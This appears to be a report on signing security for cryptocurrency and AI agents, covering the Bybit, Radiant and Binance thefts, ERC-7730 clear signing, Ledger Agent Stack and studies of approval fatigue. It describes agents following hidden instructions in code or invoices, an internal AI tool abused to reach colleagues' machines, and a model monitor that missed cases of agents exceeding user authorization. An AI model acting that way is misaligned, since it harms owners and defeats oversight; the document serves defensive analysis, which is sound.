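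### Why three signers were no better than one

Requiring three signatures protects a company if one signer is dishonest or loses a key. It also helps against mistakes when signers make them independently. If each had a one-in-ten chance of missing a false payment, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. At Bybit, however, a single altered file controlled what all three saw on their computers. Their separate hardware wallets all received the same false message, and any that displayed it would have shown the same hard-to-read fields.

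Rivas and colleagues suggest two changes that do not rely on signers spotting a hidden change. Bybit could have used a simpler contract that could only send ether and tokens, with no delegatecall. It could also have run an internal service that compared each transaction with fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients. Since anyone can submit a message once it has enough signatures, the service would have to check it before the last person signs.

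Another approach is to check the code that the website serves. In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing a Trillion Dollar Security grant for WEBCAT* described new funding for a tool that lets browsers verify that a site is serving the code its developers published. The tool would detect a file swapped on the server, as happened at Safe. It might not help if the attackers could also publish code in the developers' name.

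Four months before the Bybit theft, attackers used much the same method against Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending project. On September 11, 2024, a Radiant developer received a Telegram message that seemed to come from a former contractor, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*. The attackers then infected the computers of at least three core contributors, and on October 16 they took about $50 million. Safe's interface showed legitimate transactions while the devices signed malicious ones, according to Radiant's own report, which DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes. The malware was on each signer's computer rather than on Safe's server, so the attackers had to deceive the signers one by one. Halborn points out that Radiant had eleven possible signers, which gave the attackers more people to target. The team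 had simulated and reviewed its transactions beforehand, but the signers blind-signed on their devices and did not notice the substitution. Some transactions failed in normal use, so the failures caused by the attack did not alarm anyone.

### "What you see is what you sign"

Researchers were discussing this problem in the 1990s, before cryptocurrency existed, under the name "what you see is what you sign". They were concerned with digital signatures made with smart cards. A smart card keeps its key safe but has no screen, so the user reads a contract on the computer and enters a PIN. The card then signs whatever the computer sends it, which may be a different contract. The signature is valid, and the user cannot show that the text on the screen was different.

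A hardware wallet adds a screen, which is enough for checking a simple bitcoin payment. For a smart contract call, the device receives only a function code and some numbers, and it needs outside information to turn them into a readable description. Clear signing is meant to supply that information, so that the device's own screen can show the decoded effect of a transaction before the user approves it.

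### How a device learns to describe a contract

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) is a proposed Ethereum standard for the descriptions. A description, called a descriptor, is a small file with three main parts:

- The context lists the contracts that the file describes, by blockchain and address.
- The metadata gives names and constants, such as the name of the company that runs the contract.
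- The display section gives a short statement of intent for each function, such as "Send", and a rule for showing each value.

Suppose a transaction calls the contract for USDT, a token worth about a dollar. The raw data consists of the function code a9059cbb, a recipient's address and the number 100000000. The wallet checks that the context lists this contract, finds the function with that code and applies the rules. USDT amounts have six decimal places, so the number becomes 100, and the wallet can display "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth".

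The check on the contract's address matters because a function code depends only on the function's name and the types of its inputs. The attackers' false "transfer" function therefore had the same code as the real one, a9059cbb. A wallet that relied on the code alone would have described the Bybit attack as a transfer of zero tokens. Under ERC-7730, a wallet must not apply the USDT description to a contract that the file does not list.

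*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), the Ethereum Foundation's announcement of the standard, cites Bybit as an example of the losses the standard should prevent. The standard might well have prevented that theft. With a descriptor for Safe's contract, a device could have displayed the operation type in words and a warning that the contract being called was unrecognized. That would have looked strange during a routine transfer of ether. But the device could not have shown the signers that the call would replace the wallet's rules, because nobody would have written an honest description of the attackers' contract.

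### Who writes and checks the descriptions

Anyone can submit a descriptor, though Castillo and colleagues expect each application's developers to be best placed to write it. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* explains that wallets download descriptors from a shared registry, so developers can add one for a contract already in use without changing the contract. Independent reviewers attest that a descriptor is accurate, and each wallet maker decides whose attestations to trust. Ledger began the project in 2023 and handed it over to the Ethereum Foundation on May 12, 2026 (Ledger, 2026). The handover probably makes it easier for Ledger's competitors to adopt the format.

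This arrangement also gives attackers a new target. A false descriptor could make a dangerous transaction look harmless, as could a worthless token that reports its name as "USDT". ERC-7730 recommends that registries require proof of who submitted each file, keep a public history of changes and have several parties approve them. In the *EIP-7730* discussion thread, contributors disagree about what a wallet should do when reviewers withdraw an attestation. One thinks the wallet need only refuse to clear-sign. Another wants a separate status for descriptors removed as malicious, because missing and fraudulent descriptions call for different warnings.

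The Cryptonomist (2026) lists Ledger, Trezor, MetaMask, Keycard and Fireblocks among the early supporters, and Trezor planned to add the feature by June 30, 2026. In late November, ERC-7730 was still officially a draft, although developers were already using the second major version of its file format. A wallet that supports the format still needs a descriptor for each contract its owner uses. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* calls it "non-trivial" to extend the system to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets. Castillo and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be that developers won't think descriptors are worth the trouble of writing.

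### What the screen still cannot show

Calls inside other calls, which are common in shared wallets like Bybit's, are a harder case than a contract with no descriptor. The device needs a descriptor for the inner call as well. If it has none, ERC-7730 lets the wallet show a hash of the data next to the target's name or address. The hash is accurate, but the signer can't tell from it what the call does, so they are blind signing the most important part. Castillo and colleagues expect hardware wallets in particular to restrict support for inner calls at first. Some newer tokens also encrypt their amounts, and a wallet that cannot decrypt them can show only a placeholder.

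Other transactions are readable, but their results are uncertain because they depend on the blockchain's state when the transactions run. In October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026) described work on "native transaction assertions" that would enforce a transaction's outcome. A related draft from Ethereum Improvement Proposals (2025) would let a contract inspect the changes a transaction has made to balances and stored data, and undo them if they break a stated condition.

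The software that draws the screen can also be wrong. Four flaws disclosed in 2026 each let a device sign something its owner had not seen:

- Ledger's Security Bulletin 024 (2026) describes a counting error. The Ethereum app stored the length of a list in a space that could hold numbers only up to 255, so it recorded a list of 257 operations as 1. In a test on a private copy of the network, the device showed one operation and its signature authorized all 257.
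- Ledger's Security Bulletin 023 (2026) concerns timing. A compromised computer could send a new command while the owner was still reading the screen, and so change what the device would sign. This appears to be the flaw that OneKey reproduced.
- In Ledger's Security Bulletin 025 (2026), the app checked the address and amount of a token payment during a swap, but not whether it was a payment. It would therefore sign a permission to spend the owner's tokens without showing it.
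- NVD's *CVE-2026-65058*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers Trezor's Safe 3, 5 and 7. They asked the owner to confirm only the first part of a long contract call but signed all of it.

The makers have fixed these flaws, and Ledger has no evidence that anyone exploited the timing flaw. The counting error is the most relevant to Bybit. Ledger names a compromised website for shared wallets as the main threat and warns that several signers' devices would all make the same mistake. The signers' checks are therefore not independent if they all use the same kind of device.

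### A display for code and cloud settings

An agent working for a software company might ask a signing module to change a cloud setting or to merge code into the version the company runs. A descriptor could turn either request into a sentence. The sentence is useful only if it describes the request the service actually carries out, so either the module must send that request itself or the service must check a signature on it.

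Some cloud settings would suit such a display well. "Make the folder 'invoices' readable by anyone on the internet (now: finance team only)" shows the object, the old value and the new one, so a manager can judge it as easily as a payment. Like an inner call with no descriptor, "Give the account 'build-server' the role 'maintainer'" is less helpful, because its effect depends on the role's permissions, which may be defined elsewhere.

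The attack on Safe itself involved a change in cloud storage. A display might have accurately described it as "Replace one JavaScript file on the live website", but Safe's developers presumably make the same kind of request whenever they release a new version.

Merges are even harder to summarize for an approver. A device could show "Merge 4 commits into the main branch of 'payments': 212 lines in 9 files, all tests passed". These facts can be checked, but the approver can't learn from them what the code does. The device could also show the commit hash, which identifies the exact code, but a person can't read a hash any better than the encoded data in the Bybit message. Approving a merge is like approving a delegatecall, since it lets new code run with the owner's powers. Even a merge that changes one line can be dangerous, because a new version number can bring in an outside package as harmful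 as the malicious copies of Nx.

A plain-language summary would be easier to read, but if the agent writes it, the approver is relying on the party whose request needs checking, as Bybit's signers relied on Safe's altered page. A second AI model could write the summary instead, but it would have to read the same code and might follow instructions hidden there. The device could more reliably report narrower facts, such as whether the merge changes the list of outside packages or the deployment scripts. A person would have to read the code to check anything else, using a computer that the agent cannot alter.

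## The Binance theft: a signing service accepted the wrong caller

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. They stole credentials that let them run a program inside Binance's network, and that program got Binance's signing service to sign payments to them. Nobody approved these payments, because they came from hot wallets, which stay online and pay customers' withdrawals automatically, whereas at Bybit three people had approved the altered message on hardware wallets.

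### From a job interview to the signing service

Binance published an incident report on November 3. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest summary. The report refers to three unnamed engineers as A, B and C.

1. In June, Engineer A, who deployed wallet software, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a fake copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what A and A's colleagues worked on.
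2. In September, a fake recruiter contacted Engineer B through a genuine job site. During the second interview, B downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer, and malicious code in it ran during setup. Binance's security software did not detect it.
3. On October 20, the attackers used an internal AI tool, which they reached from B's computer, to compromise the computers of A and C. On A's computer they found a token for deploying containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers.
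4. On October 29, between 17:15 and 19:56, the attackers logged in to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy a container and triggered a malicious script. The first payments left at 20:05 UTC.

Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, describes the June download as a malicious installer for a popular AI coding tool. Both descriptions may be right, since developers often use Homebrew to install such tools. Greig adds that the attackers started the first transactions through an internal wallet signing service. Neither account explains what the service checked before it signed.

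A's stolen credentials worked from C's computer, so the deployment token was apparently a bearer token. The attackers could use it to run code that reached the signing service.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Binance says it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026.

### What the AI tool contributed

The AI tool helped the attackers get from B, whose computer they controlled, to two engineers who worked on wallets. Binance's report, as Muncaster and Greig summarize it, does not explain how. The attackers presumably had the same access to the tool as B. If the tool could do things on colleagues' computers that B could not do directly, it was a confused deputy. If it had only B's rights, a shared folder or a remote login program might have worked just as well. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls,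 which would be sensible in either case.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, points out that the attack was new because it involved the victim's AI, rather than the attackers'. The other steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. That seems right, and the newspaper goes beyond the published facts when it describes the AI as "a weapon". Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. This would probably have stopped the September attack before the AI tool played a part.

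### Stolen keys or stolen access

It was unclear at first whether the thieves had copied Binance's keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted on October 30, blamed a compromised laptop that gave an attacker access to a service container, and said there was no evidence of a key leak. But FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of an analysis by the security company Blockaid, said the attacker held a leaked copy of the key to Binance 14, the exchange's biggest Ethereum hot wallet.

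Azuma (2026), in *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘*, argued the same day that the attackers had almost certainly manipulated the signing system instead. Azuma gives two reasons:

- The attackers submitted 50 signed messages with consecutive sequence numbers, only one of which could work. Azuma thinks a thief with the key would not have needed to guess. This is weak evidence, because Binance 14 was sending payments constantly, and its next sequence number would have been just as hard to predict for someone who had the key.
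- Wallets on several blockchains, with different keys and signature methods, paid the attackers at almost the same time. This is better evidence. One signing service that controlled all the wallets would explain it simply, whereas a key thief would have needed many separate keys. It does not rule out a thief who found them all in one place.

A valid signature on the blockchain does not show where the key was, so Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* treats who was able to sign as the open question.

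The incident report supports Azuma's conclusion, since it describes the attackers using the signing service. But it is Binance's account of its own failure, and outsiders have not yet confirmed it. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Binance has hired three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to conduct reviews. *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes Verichains' review as comprehensive and independent. None appears to have published findings by early December.

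### A key split among machines

Azuma assumes, based on what large exchanges usually do, that Binance protected its keys with hardware security modules and multiparty computation (MPC). Binance did not disclose this. In MPC, several machines each hold a share of a key and sign together, so no machine ever holds the whole key.

For example, three machines could hold the toy private key from the signing equation, 7, as the shares 3, 10 and 17. The shares add up to 30, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23. A thief who copies the first two shares learns nothing about the key, because the third share could be any number from 0 to 22 and each would give a different key.

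To sign, each machine calculates with its own share and sends the others only intermediate results, which combine into one ordinary signature. ECDSA needs extra steps, because the machines must also compute t⁻¹ without any of them learning t. Many systems split the key differently, so that only some of the shares are needed, for example two out of three, and the money stays accessible if one machine breaks.

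A hardware signer keeps the whole key in one device and depends on that device to resist attack. With MPC, a thief has to break into several machines, which can be ordinary servers. A hardware wallet also has a screen and a button for its owner to approve transactions, while an MPC system for hot wallets takes requests from other programs all day. The Binance 14 wallet alone has sent 18.9 million transactions, far too many for people to approve one by one.

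Unlike Bybit's wallet, which required three signatures, an MPC system produces only one, so the blockchain has no record of how many machines took part.

Splitting a key among several machines helps against false requests only if the machines check requests independently. If they all relied on the same service to decide which requests were legitimate, an attacker who controlled that service would get valid signatures, just as Bybit's attackers got three by altering one website.

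### One delegation that stayed in force

Ethereum's Pectra upgrade in May 2025 introduced EIP-7702, which lets an ordinary account, controlled by one key, sign a delegation. This message names a smart contract whose code can then run as if it belonged to the account. One legitimate use is bundling ten payments into one transaction. The effect is similar to the delegatecall in the Bybit theft, except that a delegation stays in force after the transaction ends.

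Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains why the attackers wanted a delegation. Binance 14 held 64 different assets, so emptying it with ordinary payments would have taken 64 signatures, and someone might have noticed any one of them. With a delegation, the attackers needed only one valid signature to take everything.

A delegation must carry the account's current sequence number. The attackers could not predict it, so they obtained 50 delegations with consecutive numbers, all signed with Binance 14's key, and submitted them together at 20:20:59 UTC. According to *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026), one had the right number and the network ignored the other 49. The delegations were 50 signed authorizations inside one transaction, although Greig's account mentions "50 other transactions".

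Binance suspended withdrawals, which would stop its systems from signing new payments for customers. This had no effect on the delegation, because the attackers' contract moved money whenever their own account called it, with no further signatures from Binance. A delegation lasts until the same key signs a replacement or a cancellation. A new wallet with a new key would not have helped either, since the attackers would still have controlled the old account.

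The delegation also gave the attackers access to money outside Binance 14. A second Binance account held USDC, another dollar token, which only Binance 14 could move. The attackers used Binance 14 to take $780 million from this account and then another $43 million. Donnelly notes that Binance's own operations meanwhile kept sending money to Binance 14.

Binance canceled the delegation at 00:10:35 UTC, nearly four hours after it took effect. The company acknowledged that it lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke the attackers' access and authorizations.

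None of this required a flaw in EIP-7702. Derek Chiang, founder of the wallet company ZeroDev, explains in EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-7702 Lets Wallets Group Actions With Signed Authorization* (2026) that an attacker needs either the account's private key or a valid signed authorization.

### Times and amounts

The details of the main transfers below come from the combined accounts of Tomlin, Donnelly and Muncaster. The bitcoin and Tron times come from *币安惊魂夜*, by 龙, and are converted from Beijing time.

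| Time (UTC), October 29 | Assets taken | Approximate value | Authorized by |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20:05 | 233.46 million XRP, 970,500 SOL, 44.2 million OP | nearly $400 million | Ordinary signed payments |
| 20:20 | 18,270 bitcoin | $1.4 billion | Ordinary signed payments |
| 20:22 | 612.7 million USDT on the Tron network | $613 million | Ordinary signed payments |
| 20:24:23 | 167,464 ether and 63 tokens, including 1.6 billion USDT, from Binance 14 | $2.53 billion | Delegation |
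| 20:24:47 | 28,005.6 ether and eight tokens from Binance 16 | over $60 million for the ether | Ordinary signed payments |
| Later | 823 million USDC | $823 million | Delegation |

These amounts add up to about $5.8 billion. The rest presumably consists of Binance 16's eight tokens and smaller payments on Arbitrum, Avalanche and other networks. The delegation accounts for about $3.4 billion, a little over half of the total.

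Published totals differ mainly because people counted at different times. Blockaid's early count was at least $5.5 billion. The tracing company TRM Labs found $6.36 billion on ten blockchains, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). Binance's report gives $6.34 billion.

Accounts of how long the theft took also differ. Donnelly writes that most of the money left in about 20 minutes, and 龙 cites an estimate of about 40 minutes for nearly all of it. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorized withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, which roughly matches how long the delegation lasted.

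Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, mostly in tokens whose issuers can block an address, which nobody can do with bitcoin or ether. Binance promised to cover all losses, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31.

### Checking the caller but not the purpose

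If Binance's account is right, the thieves copied the credential of someone who could put software within reach of the wallet keys, but not the keys themselves. Any signing module has this problem, because it needs some way to recognize its callers. Suppose the small firm from the invoice example keeps its bank key in a module, and its agent identifies itself to the module with a token stored on a laptop. A thief who copies the token can request payments without ever seeing the bank key. Keeping the token in hardware would prevent copying, but malware on the laptop could still use it. Binance's attackers controlled the engineers' computers.

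A signer could also check whether a request has a legitimate purpose. An exchange is well placed to do this because every customer withdrawal should match a request from the customer and a reduction in their balance. A signing service that checked for this match would have had reason to refuse to send the thieves 18,270 bitcoin. It would also need rules for the exchange's own transfers between wallets, which no customer requests.

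Checking the kind of message also helps. A wallet that only pays withdrawals may never need to sign a delegation, so its signer could reject all delegations. The thieves might then have made 64 ordinary payments, but each would have needed a new signature, and shutting down the signing service would have stopped any further payments. Limits on amounts, which some agent wallets enforce, would also have slowed the theft.

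These checks are useful only if an attacker cannot switch them off. Binance's attackers had a token that let them deploy their own software, so a rule would not have stopped them if the token also let them replace the software enforcing it. Either the signer itself or a separate system with different credentials has to enforce the rules. Binance has strengthened the risk controls on its wallet services since the theft.

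The purpose of an AI agent's request is often harder to check, because an exchange has its own record of what a customer asked for, while an agent may be acting on an email from a stranger. For the 4,800-euro invoice, the module could look up the original order and the supplier's account number in the firm's records instead of relying on the agent's summary.

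## Ledger Agent Stack: a person approves each request on a device

Ledger Agent Stack is an open-source toolkit that lets an AI agent prepare a cryptocurrency payment, but the money moves only after a person reads and confirms the payment on a Ledger device. Binance's hot wallets, by contrast, sent money to the thieves without a person's approval. Ledger Agent Stack is the most direct application of the hardware wallet model to agents, because the device does the same job as before and the agent takes over preparing transactions on the host.

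Ledger (2026) released a preview of Agent Stack on June 10, after a private trial with more than 1,000 agents. It launched the toolkit on July 16, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026). The toolkit includes the Ledger Wallet CLI, a command-line program that agents can use to check balances and prepare payments. It also has written instructions for coding agents on adding a Ledger approval step to other software, and two programs for companies and shared wallets. Ledger later added Agent Intent, a queue where agents leave requests for their owner.

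### From registration to signature

Ledger calls a structured request for an action an "intent". Suppose the small firm's supplier sends an invoice for 5,000 USDC. Tessl's *wallet-cli-usage*, a public copy of Ledger's instructions for agents, describes the commands the firm's agent would use.

1. Registration. The agent runs a command that generates a key pair for it and stores the private key in the operating system's keychain. The command prints a link and a fingerprint, a short code computed from the public key, and then waits up to 30 minutes by default. The bookkeeper opens the link and approves the agent if the fingerprint there is the same. A different fingerprint means that someone tampered with the request or that it came from another agent.
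2. Request. The agent gives the paying account, the recipient's address, the amount, the token and a fee level, and may add a description such as "Invoice #42". The program checks the address for typing errors and the token's name against its contract. It then signs the request with the agent's key and sends it to Ledger's service.
3. Queue. The request waits for the bookkeeper. Meanwhile the agent can check its status or cancel it, but cannot edit it.
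4. Review. The bookkeeper opens the request on Ledger's website and connects the device. According to Ledger's *Signing transactions and messages*, the first page on the device gives the network and the type of operation, such as a payment or a swap of one token for another. The recipient and amount follow.
5. Signature. The bookkeeper confirms on the device, which signs the payment. The request's status changes to "signed", and the agent can no longer cancel it.

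The agent's key only identifies who made a request. A thief who copied it could fill the queue with false requests but could not pay anyone. Ledger's preview announcement says that a compromised agent can request a signature but "cannot make your signer sign without you." That follows from the design if the device's software works correctly, but in the counting error described earlier, the device signed 257 operations after its owner approved one.

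The person still has to notice a false request. Ledger's product page quotes a developer who tested the toolkit with an invoice containing a false payment address. The agent was deceived, but the device showed the false address and the developer rejected the payment. This confirms that the device displays what it should. It is weak evidence that a bookkeeper would notice a false address, because the developer already knew about it.

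For swaps, the agent signs only the token pair, the amounts and the provider. Ledger's website gets a new price and builds the transaction when the owner opens the request. An attacker who altered that website, as the Bybit thieves altered Safe's, could presumably change the transaction after the agent had proposed it. The device's screen would then be the owner's only protection, so clear signing matters as much here as it did for Bybit.

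Agent Intent covers few of the tasks a firm's agent does. Its commands can propose payments on Ethereum and Solana, and swaps on Ethereum. Ledger's documentation gives the example of an agent that finds a flight and drafts a card payment for approval, but the published commands do not include card payments. The documentation describes all these tools as in early development.

### Remote agents and agents on the owner's computer

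Ledger designed the queue for remote agents, which run on a server and may work while their owner is asleep. In one of Ledger's examples, the owner wants to swap 20% of their USDC for ether whenever ether falls 10% within a day. The agent monitors the price and drafts the swap when that happens. If the owner approves it six hours later, the price may have changed again, so the queue suits invoices better than urgent trades.

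Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex usually run on the owner's own machine. They can also use Agent Intent, but they can make proposals only while a session is open, when someone is usually at the computer. For these agents, Ledger offers the Wallet CLI, which works with a device connected by USB. When the agent runs a payment command, the device immediately prompts the owner to confirm.

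Commands that only read information, such as balances and past payments, do not involve the device. Ledger calls them safe to run from an untrusted agent. They cannot move money, but an agent that follows a hidden instruction could still use them to reveal its owner's balances.

Many coding agents run commands in a sandbox, which limits what those commands can reach on the computer. The local arrangement requires the owner to relax this protection too, because the sandbox blocks USB devices and the keychain. Ledger instructs agents to switch it off for commands that need either one. The program also accepts raw data for smart contracts and cannot check what the data means. Ledger's instructions describe the device's screen as "the last line of defense" for such data.

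### Guarding passwords and API keys

Ledger devices can also protect secrets unrelated to cryptocurrency. Ledger's *OpenPGP encryption* explains how a device can hold a private key for OpenPGP, a long-established encryption standard. The owner encrypts a file of API keys with the matching public key, so anyone who copies the file from the laptop gets only unreadable data. Decryption works only while the device is connected. In a stricter mode, the owner must also tap the device for each decryption.

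This would have helped against malware like the Nx script, which searched for readable keys on disk. But the protection ends when an agent needs to use a key. In OpenPGP, software encrypts the file with a one-time key, which it then encrypts for the recipient. The device recovers the one-time key, and the host uses it to decrypt the file. The API key is now in the host's memory, and perhaps on its disk. Unplugging the device does not remove it from the host, and malware may be able to copy it.

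A single tap releases a token that works until someone revokes it, whereas a signing key would have stayed in the device. The device receives only the encrypted one-time key, so it cannot check or display what the agent will do with the token.

A second tool, the Ledger Key Ring, gives less protection because it needs the device only during setup. Afterwards, the computer can decrypt files with a password and a network connection. Ledger warns that other programs running under the same user account may be able to read this password while a command is using it. Ledger also instructs agents never to handle the password and never to print a decrypted secret, because it would end up in the agent's transcript. An agent that follows a hidden instruction might ignore both rules.

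The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) quotes Ledger's description of the toolkit at launch as designed to ensure that "sensitive information cannot be accessed without explicit human confirmation". This holds for a file encrypted with OpenPGP in the stricter mode, until the first tap, but not for the ordinary OpenPGP mode or the Key Ring.

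A person can also use the device as a security key to log in to services such as GitHub, npm and 1Password. A stolen password is then not enough to log in, but an agent can still use a session its owner has already opened.

### The roadmap and what Ledger delivered

Ledger's *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust*, published in April 2026, set out what the company planned to release that year.

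| Feature | Planned for | What Ledger promised | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and CLI | April–June | Commands and instructions for agents | Available since the June preview |
| Agent Identity | April–June | An identity anchored in Ledger hardware and registered on a blockchain | Agents have a software identity, with its key in the computer's keychain |
| Agent Intents | July–September | Requests that a person approves on a device | Available for some payments and swaps, in early development |
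| Agent Policies | July–September | Spending limits and other rules, enforced in an HSM | "Coming soon" |
| Proof of Human | October–December | Evidence that a real, unique person is behind an agent | "Coming soon" |

The "coming soon" labels are from Ledger's product page, which may be out of date, since it also labels Agent Intent that way. But the developer documentation does not list policies among the toolkit's capabilities either. Corporate customers of Ledger Enterprise, a separate and older product, can already set rules that an HSM enforces.

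The stack's most important gap is its lack of policies. In April, Ledger promised that agents could act freely within limits and that a person would handle only the exceptions, but for now a person has to approve every request in the Agent Intent queue.

Foundation makes a similar argument and, like Ledger, sells the devices it recommends. It adds that an agent must not be able to change the rules that govern it or approve its own exceptions, and warns that approving a notification on a phone can become "just another reflexive tap". That seems right, but the same could happen on Foundation's own device, because a separate screen prevents malware on the phone from changing the text but doesn't ensure that the owner reads it.

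In November, privacy enthusiasts also discovered, to users' surprise, that the software kit wallet apps use to connect to Ledger devices was sending transaction details to Ledger's servers by default (Wise, 2026, *Ledger’s SDK snitched users’ transaction data and device info*). This is a privacy problem rather than a leak of keys, but it is a reason to want independent reviews of the new agent tools as well.

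### How carefully people read approval prompts

Much of the evidence on whether people pay attention to agents' requests comes from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

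Anthropic published these results to support its "auto mode", in which an AI model checks commands in place of the user. The model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding the human check would have raised the total to just 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own money may do better. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

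*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in real work. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation. They had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, so it may have improved. But a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which counts against better code as the explanation. Reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, since approval of code written by people fell over the same months.

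Some users stop reading prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing its contents. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

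None of these studies tested approvals on a hardware device. A payment with a name and an amount is easier to judge than a command, and picking up a device takes more effort than pressing a key. Anthropic's data also suggest that people examine some decisions more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people do not approve everything automatically.

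### One day of approvals

Anthropic estimates that developers make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. An office agent could easily generate as many. The small firm's agent might handle 40 invoices a day. For each one, it reads an email, looks up the order, checks the supplier's record, updates the accounts, makes a payment and sends a confirmation. If each of the six steps used a credential and needed a tap, the bookkeeper would get 240 requests a day.

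Reviewing the requests would take an hour at 15 seconds each. If the bookkeeper caught harmful requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, they would approve a harmful request late in the day 19 times out of 20.

Asking the bookkeeper to approve only payments would reduce the total to 40 requests, which would take ten minutes to review. If 35 of those were small payments to accounts the firm had used before, and the firm let them through without asking the bookkeeper, five would remain. The bookkeeper could then spend two minutes on each in the same ten minutes, enough time to find the supplier's account number in the firm's records and compare it with the one on the device.

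### Who decides what needs approval

Ledger argues that only consequential actions should need a person's approval, to avoid fatigue. In Foundation's similar examples, an agent may edit a file or draft an email on its own, but should need approval to release software to customers or send a large bank transfer.

In Ledger Enterprise, an authorized person uses a Ledger device to set the rules in advance, and an HSM applies them. The agent cannot set or influence the rules. They can depend on the amount, the recipient or the time of day, and can require several approvers, such as three out of five people including the chief financial officer.

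Claude Code's auto mode divides the decision among Anthropic, the user or company, and an AI model. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without further checks. Most other actions go to the model, which applies Anthropic's default rules and any changes the user or company has made. The model can handle far more kinds of action than a list of amounts and recipients can, but it is less predictable. In an early test on 52 real cases where the agent had done more than the user had authorized, the model missed 17%. In most of these misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

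Fixed rules avoid that kind of misjudgment, but they can allow harmful actions that stay within the limits. One of Ledger's examples is a limit of $500 a day. An agent deceived by a false invoice could pay the attacker up to that amount every day without triggering an approval request, or up to $10,000 over 20 working days. Whoever sets such a limit also has to decide how often someone will check the payments made under it.

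## A hardware keystore as an agent's tool: the 2026 experiment

Ledger's toolkit refers every payment to a person. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026), of Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, tried to let software decide most requests and refer only the rest. They let AI agents request signatures from a keystore through a series of checks, and tested whether hidden instructions could still get something signed. None of the 144 attacks succeeded with this protection, compared with 18.1% in the runs without it.

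The agents in the experiment signed documents and code, not payments. Programmers sign git commits, which record changes to code, so that others can check who made each change. A false signature could lead a company to run an attacker's code.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

Sambrook and Sovio treat the keystore as a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the original case, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write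 there, it overwrote the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, but it became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular file.

Hardy explains why checking file names would not have solved this. A rule against writing to the billing file by name would not protect other sensitive files, and someone would have to extend it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. A rule against writing anywhere in the directory would block people entitled to write there. Tymshare instead added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some of its programs soon needed more than two.

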